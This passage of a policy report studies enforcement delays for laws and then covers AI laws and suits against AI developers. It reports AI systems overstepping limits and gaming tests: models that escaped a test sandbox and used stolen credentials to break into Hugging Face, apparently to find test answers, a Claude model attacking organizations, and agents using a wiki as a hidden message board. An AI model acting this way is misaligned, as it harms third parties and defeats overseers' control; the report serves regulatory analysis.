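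However, all these studies could miss the worst delays. The Interior Department study measured time from the published proposal, so it left out the drafting and any rule that officials never attempted. Johnson notes that the EPA may have avoided the most contentious subjects. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports an average of more than four years for rules that began with an advance notice, an optional early step, but cautions that agencies may use this step for harder rules. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied to the Yackees that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, and he considers those deadlines a better standard than the pace of earlier decades.

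An agency can take much longer to propose a rule than to finalize it after the proposal. Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the legislature*, matched almost 350 statutes with the Interior Department rules that followed. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, they put the median time from statute to draft rule at just over a year when Congress expressly ordered a rule, and at many years when it only gave the agency broad power. Yackee and Yackee (2016) found that agencies issued binding rules in response to only about two fifths of the authorizations in the study.

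### Deadlines for writing the rules

Legislatures often try to prevent such delay by setting a deadline. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed American agencies up only modestly. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) found that about 8% of rulemakings had a deadline set by statute, and that agencies finished these an average of 386 days late, or 508 days late for significant rules. Those averages cover only rules that agencies completed, so they have the same bias as an average that covers only enforced laws.

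*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) found that agencies missed about half of the statutory deadlines with usable dates between 1995 and 2014, or more than 1,400. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set. Atherley attributes the difference partly to judges being able to enforce court orders, while Congress can rarely sue over a missed deadline. Court deadlines may also be easier to meet, since they often come after an agency has spent years on the rule.

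The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled American financial regulation, required about 400 rules, many of them within a year. The law firm Davis Polk tracked these rules, and the table uses its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and its later reports from 2013, 2014 and 2016.

| Date | Deadlines passed | Final rule issued | No final rule yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 85 | 136 (62%) |
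| July 2013 | 279 | 107 | 172 (62%) |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 | 127 (45%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 61 (23%) |

Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only if the rule was still unfinished on the day of the report, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). A rule finished three years late therefore no longer counted as missed, so the falling percentages don't mean that agencies became more punctual. The deadlines may also have been unrealistic. Wu notes that the agencies and some legislators argued this at the time.

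The first sanction under the act did not have to wait for the overdue rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its order against Capital One on 18 July 2012, the same date as the first Davis Polk count in the table. The bureau relied on the act's general ban on deceptive practices, which it could enforce without first writing a rule. A law that combines a broad prohibition with detailed rules can lead to an early sanction even when most of the rules are late.

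### Budgets and staff

The evidence that regulators with more money act sooner is thin and mostly indirect. Yackee and Yackee compared budgets with rulemaking at four Interior Department agencies. The two whose budgets fell issued fewer rules, and the two whose budgets rose issued more.

The link between budget and output is only an association, and it concerns rules rather than sanctions. Congress gave the Fish and Wildlife Service a large new task in 1973, which could have raised both its budget and its output. Testing whether funding affects output would require comparing cases before and after a funding change unrelated to workload, such as a government-wide hiring freeze.

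The international record is also mixed. China's competition agencies had one of the world's largest budgets in 2010 but closed no abuse of dominance case with a remedy that year. Ireland's data protection authority had more than 130 staff when it had yet to fine a private company under the GDPR. But Brazil's authority issued its first fine soon after it became fully staffed, and New York City's department, which received no new money for its hiring law, is not known to have fined anyone. These cases fit the idea that a regulator needs a minimum level of resources before it can act, but give little support to the idea that each extra investigator brings the first sanction closer.

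### Rich targets and foreign ones

Laws aimed at a few large platforms have a shorter median lag than the other laws, and the difference is wider for meaningful sanctions, at 38 months compared with 89. These laws are enforced sooner even though wealthy companies can afford to contest every step of a case and can also delay the rules, as Washington Monthly says the financial industry did through the Dodd-Frank comment periods.

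This is probably because a regulator enforcing a narrow law has no small firms to start with, while under a broad law it can fine a café or a telemarketer first and leave the hard cases for later. But the platform laws are also recent, and experienced authorities enforce them, so the difference may have little to do with how many firms each law covers.

The GDPR is the only law in the pooled set that routes cases through a lead authority, so the set can't be used to test how cross-border procedure affects the delay. In Ireland's WhatsApp case, review by other authorities accounted for only about a quarter of the case's length.

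### Incidents and politics

A public incident gives a regulator evidence, a reason to hurry and a company in no position to resist. Japan's order three days after the Coincheck theft is the clearest example. Data breaches also led to first sanctions in Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, but these came 22 to 27 months after enforcement powers began, close to the median of 24 for the whole set. An incident can speed up enforcement only if it happens when the regulator is ready to act, and the timing is largely luck.

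Incidents can have a stronger effect on rulemaking. In 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. According to Yackee and Yackee, the US Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year, but it proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. The new law authorized and instructed the bureau to propose rules, so the explosion alone did not cause the increase.

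Governments that don't want a law enforced can delay its start, leave posts empty or withhold money. India's Competition Act and South Africa's privacy law let the government choose when the main duties began, and had the longest waits in the set, at 76 and 91 months. Reluctance is hard to prove in either case, because India also faced a court challenge and South Africa had to build a regulator.

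*Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), which analyses more than 11,000 rules from 150 American bureaus, finds that agencies also hurry to complete a rule when the political climate suits them and otherwise wait for it to improve. An observer usually can't tell from one late rule whether the cause was deliberate waiting or ordinary slowness. Similarly, The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) argues that a single slow rule cannot show whether White House review, uncertainty about the policy or an internal dispute delayed it.

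### Delay that legislators choose

Some of the delay is deliberate. The GDPR's built-in grace period accounts for 25 of the 26 months before its first sanction. Illinois's biometric law had no grace period, so its 98-month delay had other causes. Thailand's delay came partly from the law's text and partly from the government, which twice postponed the date the law had set.

A law's enforcement deadline can move by many years. The American REAL ID Act of 2005 set security standards for identity cards, and *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) gives its enforcement deadline as 7 May 2025, 17 years after the original one. Legislators can also postpone a deadline themselves, as the EU did in 2026 with some duties under its AI Act.

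Legislators sometimes choose delay indirectly, through rulemaking procedures. Haeder and Yackee cite political scientists who argued that delay is built into American rulemaking on purpose, partly at the request of legislators. Legislators can therefore promise quick action in a statute while relying on procedures that make it unlikely.

A forecaster can read the grace period in the statute, though it is safer to treat it as a minimum. They have to estimate any further delay from the record of similar laws.

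### The case for waiting

Firms may need months to redesign products, renegotiate contracts or find out what data they hold. If they can't finish in time, strict enforcement can hurt the people the law is meant to protect. European banks would have had to decline many genuine purchases if they had applied the new payment checks on the original date.

Regulators can also make worse decisions when they hurry. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* summarizes two studies. One scored about a decade of the EPA's regulatory analyses and found that those given more time were better. The other found that when the US Food and Drug Administration worked under a deadline, it was more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected, and it postponed other work to meet the deadline.

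Another risk of hurrying a first case is that a court may reject it and narrow the law for later ones. Britain's first GDPR order came six weeks after the law began to apply, and the regulator replaced it with a narrower one within months. But slow cases fail as well. A court set aside Luxembourg's fine on Amazon, which came 38 months after the GDPR began to apply, while France's fine on Google came after eight months and survived its appeal.

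Waiting also leaves people at risk, as Coincheck's customers were during Japan's transitional period. California's right to cure was a compromise. The duties applied on schedule, but firms had a chance to fix a violation before the state could sue.

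## AI laws and their enforcement so far

No regulator is publicly known to have fined a company or issued a binding order yet under any of the AI laws in this section. The oldest of these laws, Colorado's, dates only from May 2024, and about half of the laws in the pooled set took more than 52 months to reach a first sanction. New York City's law on hiring software is older, at 59 months, and has no known fine either. Enforcement has gone furthest in the EU, where the European Commission has sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies and may soon open its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

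### The EU AI Act's dates and powers

The EU enacted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Some writers, including Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, count from August, which makes every lag seven weeks shorter.

The duties began in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, applied from February 2025. The duties on general-purpose AI models, which matter most for frontier developers, applied from 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some models also count as posing "systemic risk", chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the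 risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Instead, its AI Office, the department responsible for the Act, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office still prefers to start with these dialogues. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, almost 26 months after enactment. The GDPR's grace period was about as long, but its duties and penalties began on the same day.

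Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time probably matters little for frontier developers, because they replace their leading models within months.

The Commission can escalate a case in steps. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply, to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. As with the Digital Services Act, such commitments would not count as a sanction in this report, so the AI Act could change what a company does without ending the law's enforcement lag.

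Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that ignore an information request, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for that breach as for the others.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September, which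 must be wrong because the press had already reported on them in August.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the information requests, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

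Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. It also asked what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitored a model's use after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not among the first recipients of the Commission's safety request. Virkkunen said that the Commission did not send it to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact. But *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese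 companies that she did not identify. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office had judged insufficient.

The Commission wanted to know about two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, on a network that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models got out through a flaw they found in the one service that connected the network to the outside. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

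According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Unlike the earlier dialogues, a formal request has legal force. Companies must answer, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it still does not respond.

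None of these requests is a formal proceeding, but the Commission may open one soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the cases open in December, they will come four months after the Commission's powers began, the same delay as in its case against X under the Digital Services Act.

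The Commission faces opposing pressures over enforcement. After it fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Researchers and campaign groups have urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

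### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. On a broad reading of this exclusion, the AI Office has no authority over what a prototype does until its developer releases it, even if the prototype attacks somebody else's computers.

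The Commission's best argument is Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The mention of development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts had already questioned that view in October.

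The exemption is also weaker for a model that is already on the market. OpenAI said the models that attacked Hugging Face included "GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that it had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could still reply that it was testing a version without filters that it never offered to anyone. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has declined to comment on which of the models are available in the EU.

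The timing could cause a separate dispute, because the companies disclosed both incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied, so a fine would not punish lawful conduct, but the companies could object that the penalty did not exist at the time. The Commission could avoid that objection by examining the companies' safeguards after 2 August. If a company gave misleading answers to an information request, that would be a new breach, and the Commission could avoid most of both disputes by pursuing it.

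### Which incidents companies must report

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but companies and regulators can disagree about what is serious. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, did not report an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm the rest.

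Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv writes that it did not, while Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report on 7 September. Both could be true if OpenAI reported it late. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, according to an article that Cornelißen cites.

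On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said AI companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the Commission had sanctioned nobody and the Act's largest set of duties had not yet begun to apply.

### Staffing at the AI Office and in the member states

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Touzet counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and argued that the office should concentrate them on the few companies with the most capable models.

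Christoph cites a much higher estimate of what the office needs, from a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The compliance and safety teams together have less than half that number, and some of their staff have other duties. But staff numbers alone are a poor guide to how quickly a regulator will enforce a law, as Ireland's slow start under the GDPR showed.

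The office can also get outside help. In June 2026 the Commission announced a panel of 60 independent experts, who can warn the office about systemic risks and help it evaluate models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

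The AI Office was staffed or nearly staffed, by this report's test, when its powers began. It had a head, a budget and people who could examine models. The test also requires rules for taking a case to a decision, and the Act leaves the detailed procedure for fines to a separate regulation.

Under the Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to name those authorities. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still warned that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating the authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

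Unready national authorities matter less for frontier developers than they did under the GDPR, because the Commission investigates general-purpose models itself.

### The duties that the EU postponed

The Act's largest set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

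The amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect in late July 2026, days before the original deadline. The main high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, almost 42 months after enactment, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, almost 50 months after enactment. By comparison, nine of the 21 enforced laws in the pooled set led to a first sanction within 41 months.

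The amendment left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. It added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, which Christoph expects to strain the office's resources further.

Some supporting documents for the high-risk duties are still unfinished. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need when they assess those systems' effects on people's rights.

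### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Most of it took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed specific safety and testing obligations on developers of the largest models.

SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They may not mislead the public about whether they follow these frameworks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and protect employees who raise concerns.

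Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These reports do not have to be public.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and must prove the case in court. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The companies with the fullest duties have annual revenue above $500 million, so a penalty for one violation would usually be well below 1% of revenue. The state would probably need to prove many violations at once to meet the size test for a meaningful sanction.

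The attorney general's office is an existing regulator with limited technical expertise. In late 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one specialist, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report discussed below.

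The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

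OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company read its framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although it admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

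The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. A company that writes a vague commitment can later choose the reading that suits it, and the attorney general would have to convince a judge that the reading was wrong. But the state could also bring a case under the ban on misleading statements, since a framework that most readers would misunderstand could itself be misleading.

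The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, there was still no public sign of a case under SB 53. (The state has sued OpenAI, but under older laws.)

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty

OpenAI reportedly did not have to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face, though it reported the attack to the EU. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

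The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require physical injury or catastrophic harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the developer was running an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

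It's debatable whether the exception covers the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, but nobody had told the models to leave the company's network. Either way, the attack would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI, and the company's account mostly describes them exploiting software flaws. KQED's conclusion is therefore probably right, though for a narrower reason than the one it gives.

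A narrow reporting duty can delay enforcement, because the state may learn about problems only when a company or its victim chooses to disclose them. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not mean they have had no such incidents.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong but the work was unfinished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes SB 53 as partly a way to gather evidence for later laws. If the law is meant to gather evidence, missing reports are a more serious failure than a lack of fines.

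### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's SB 53 more closely. Its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

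The RAISE Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. The department also administers the BitLicense, and took 85 months to issue its first fine under that regime. It will now need staff who understand AI models, which it has never regulated.

Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on SB 53, according to Ziosi. The Illinois law is therefore at most about 14 months old.

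Colorado's AI Act covers a different group of companies, mainly those that make or use AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 to prevent discrimination by these systems. The duties were supposed to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. A few months later, Cease and colleagues reported that a working group was considering further changes.

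In May 2026, Colorado's legislature seems to have replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027. If so, the original act ended before anybody could enforce it, which would be a competing event of a kind the pooled set did not contain. The new law has its own enactment date, but Coloradans who expected protection in 2024 have been waiting since then.

### South Korea's promise not to fine

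South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. It took effect a year later, on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. It also places safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

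The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The ministry's power to enforce the act still dates from January 2026. The ministry could extend its promise, as the British regulator did with payment checks.

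Even after the promise expires, the maximum fine will be 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. A first sanction under the act would therefore matter only if the ministry also ordered a company to change its conduct.

### Federal proposals to override state laws

In the United States, Congress could override the state laws before anyone enforces them. A federal statute can pre-empt state laws expressly. It can also do so implicitly, when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose.

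The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years without replacing them. The Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also put some of the states' federal broadband funding at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. But courts could suspend a state law for months while they consider a lawsuit against it, as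 happened to California's privacy regulations. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws on AI development, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

Other federal bills would create new duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A violation that lasted more than four days could cost more than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A bill like this might expressly override state laws or leave the courts to decide which of them conflict with it. Passing it would also begin a new wait for first enforcement, under a new regulator.

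The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for all of these proposals. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new majority is probably less likely to support a plain ban on state AI laws, but it might accept pre-emption in exchange for strict federal rules. The president can veto any bill it passes.

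If Congress overrode SB 53 before the first penalty, that would be another competing event, unless the federal statute let California pursue earlier violations.

### Age and furthest enforcement step

The table gives each law's age in months in early December 2026 and the furthest step an enforcer has publicly taken against a company. The EU AI Act has three rows because its duties apply from different dates. The table omits China because it regulates generative AI mainly through administrative measures, which took effect in August 2023. Local Chinese regulators have already ordered some services to correct breaches or suspend functions, so the lack of sanctions in the table is not universal.

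| Law | Enacted | Duties applied | Enforcement powers | Age in months | Furthest public step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: AI Act | May 2024 | Postponed to Jun 2026, then apparently replaced | None used | Over 30 | None known |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Jun 2024 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 | Over 29 | Formal information requests, from Aug 2026 |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Jun 2024 | Feb 2025 | Aug 2026 | Over 29 | None known |
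| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Jun 2024 | Due Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | Not yet | Over 29 | None possible yet |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026, but no fines for at least a year | Over 22 | None known |
| California: SB 53 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Over 14 | None known; the state will not say whether it is investigating |
| New York: RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | Due Jan 2027 | Not yet | Over 11 | None possible yet |
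| Illinois: frontier AI law | After Sep 2025 | Not established | Not established | 14 at most | None known |

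## Older laws used against AI developers

Officials or private claimants have used consumer protection, nuisance, privacy and copyright law against frontier developers. Such cases can start within months of an incident because the laws have been in force for years. But nobody is publicly known to have used an older law to fine a frontier developer, or to win a final order against one, for losing control of a model. In November 2026 California asked a court for both a fine and a final order on those grounds.

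### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by 6 September, at most 47 days later, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure and 47 days after the subpoena.

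The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two statutes on its title page. The Unfair Competition Law, which dates from the 1930s, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance statute dates from 1872 and lets officials ask a court to end something that harms a whole community.

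Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving and endangering people. OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments. But Bonta says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. He also says that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which put everyone else on the internet at risk.

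The suit's title page doesn't list SB 53, although only Bonta's office can seek penalties under that law. The state had said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law include breaches of other statutes. Bonta accuses OpenAI, among other things, of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to breaching the SB 53 duty to follow a published safety framework. If a judge penalized OpenAI for breaching SB 53 by this route, that would count as the law's first sanction. News reports of the suit mention no such claim.

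Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking damages, but the title page doesn't list damages.

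The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court can find many violations. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the judge counted each misleading communication as a violation and imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. These include more isolated test environments, less internet access and more monitoring (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The changes may help OpenAI argue that it doesn't need a court order to make it safer, but they are less useful against the claim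 that it misled people before July.

The subpoena produced information that California's AI law had not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give full details and sent mainly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, Bonta sued without much of the evidence he had asked for, and he can now ask a judge to make OpenAI hand it over.

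Bonta also has some influence over OpenAI through charity law, because a nonprofit foundation controls the company. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. One requires an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks. The agreement restricted a frontier developer before SB 53 took effect, but it isn't a sanction because it involved no finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

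### Other American cases

Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes the suit as apparently the first by a US state against the company. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had announced in April that he would subpoena OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. He then took at most two months to sue, about as long as Bonta took after announcing his investigation.

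Uthmeier's suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. He has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation. Uthmeier wants the court to declare that marketing and selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by the privacy group EPIC.

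Boone reports that at least eight states already had cases against OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults by the time California sued. Smaller developers face similar suits. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* treats a case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, as a model for other states. Consumer law fits these cases well because they concern a product that people used and were allegedly hurt by. California's suit concerns a test that involved no customers, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements about its testing misled people or that the testing endangers the wider public.

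Bonta wasn't the first to demand information about hacking, since Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* calls him the latest. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

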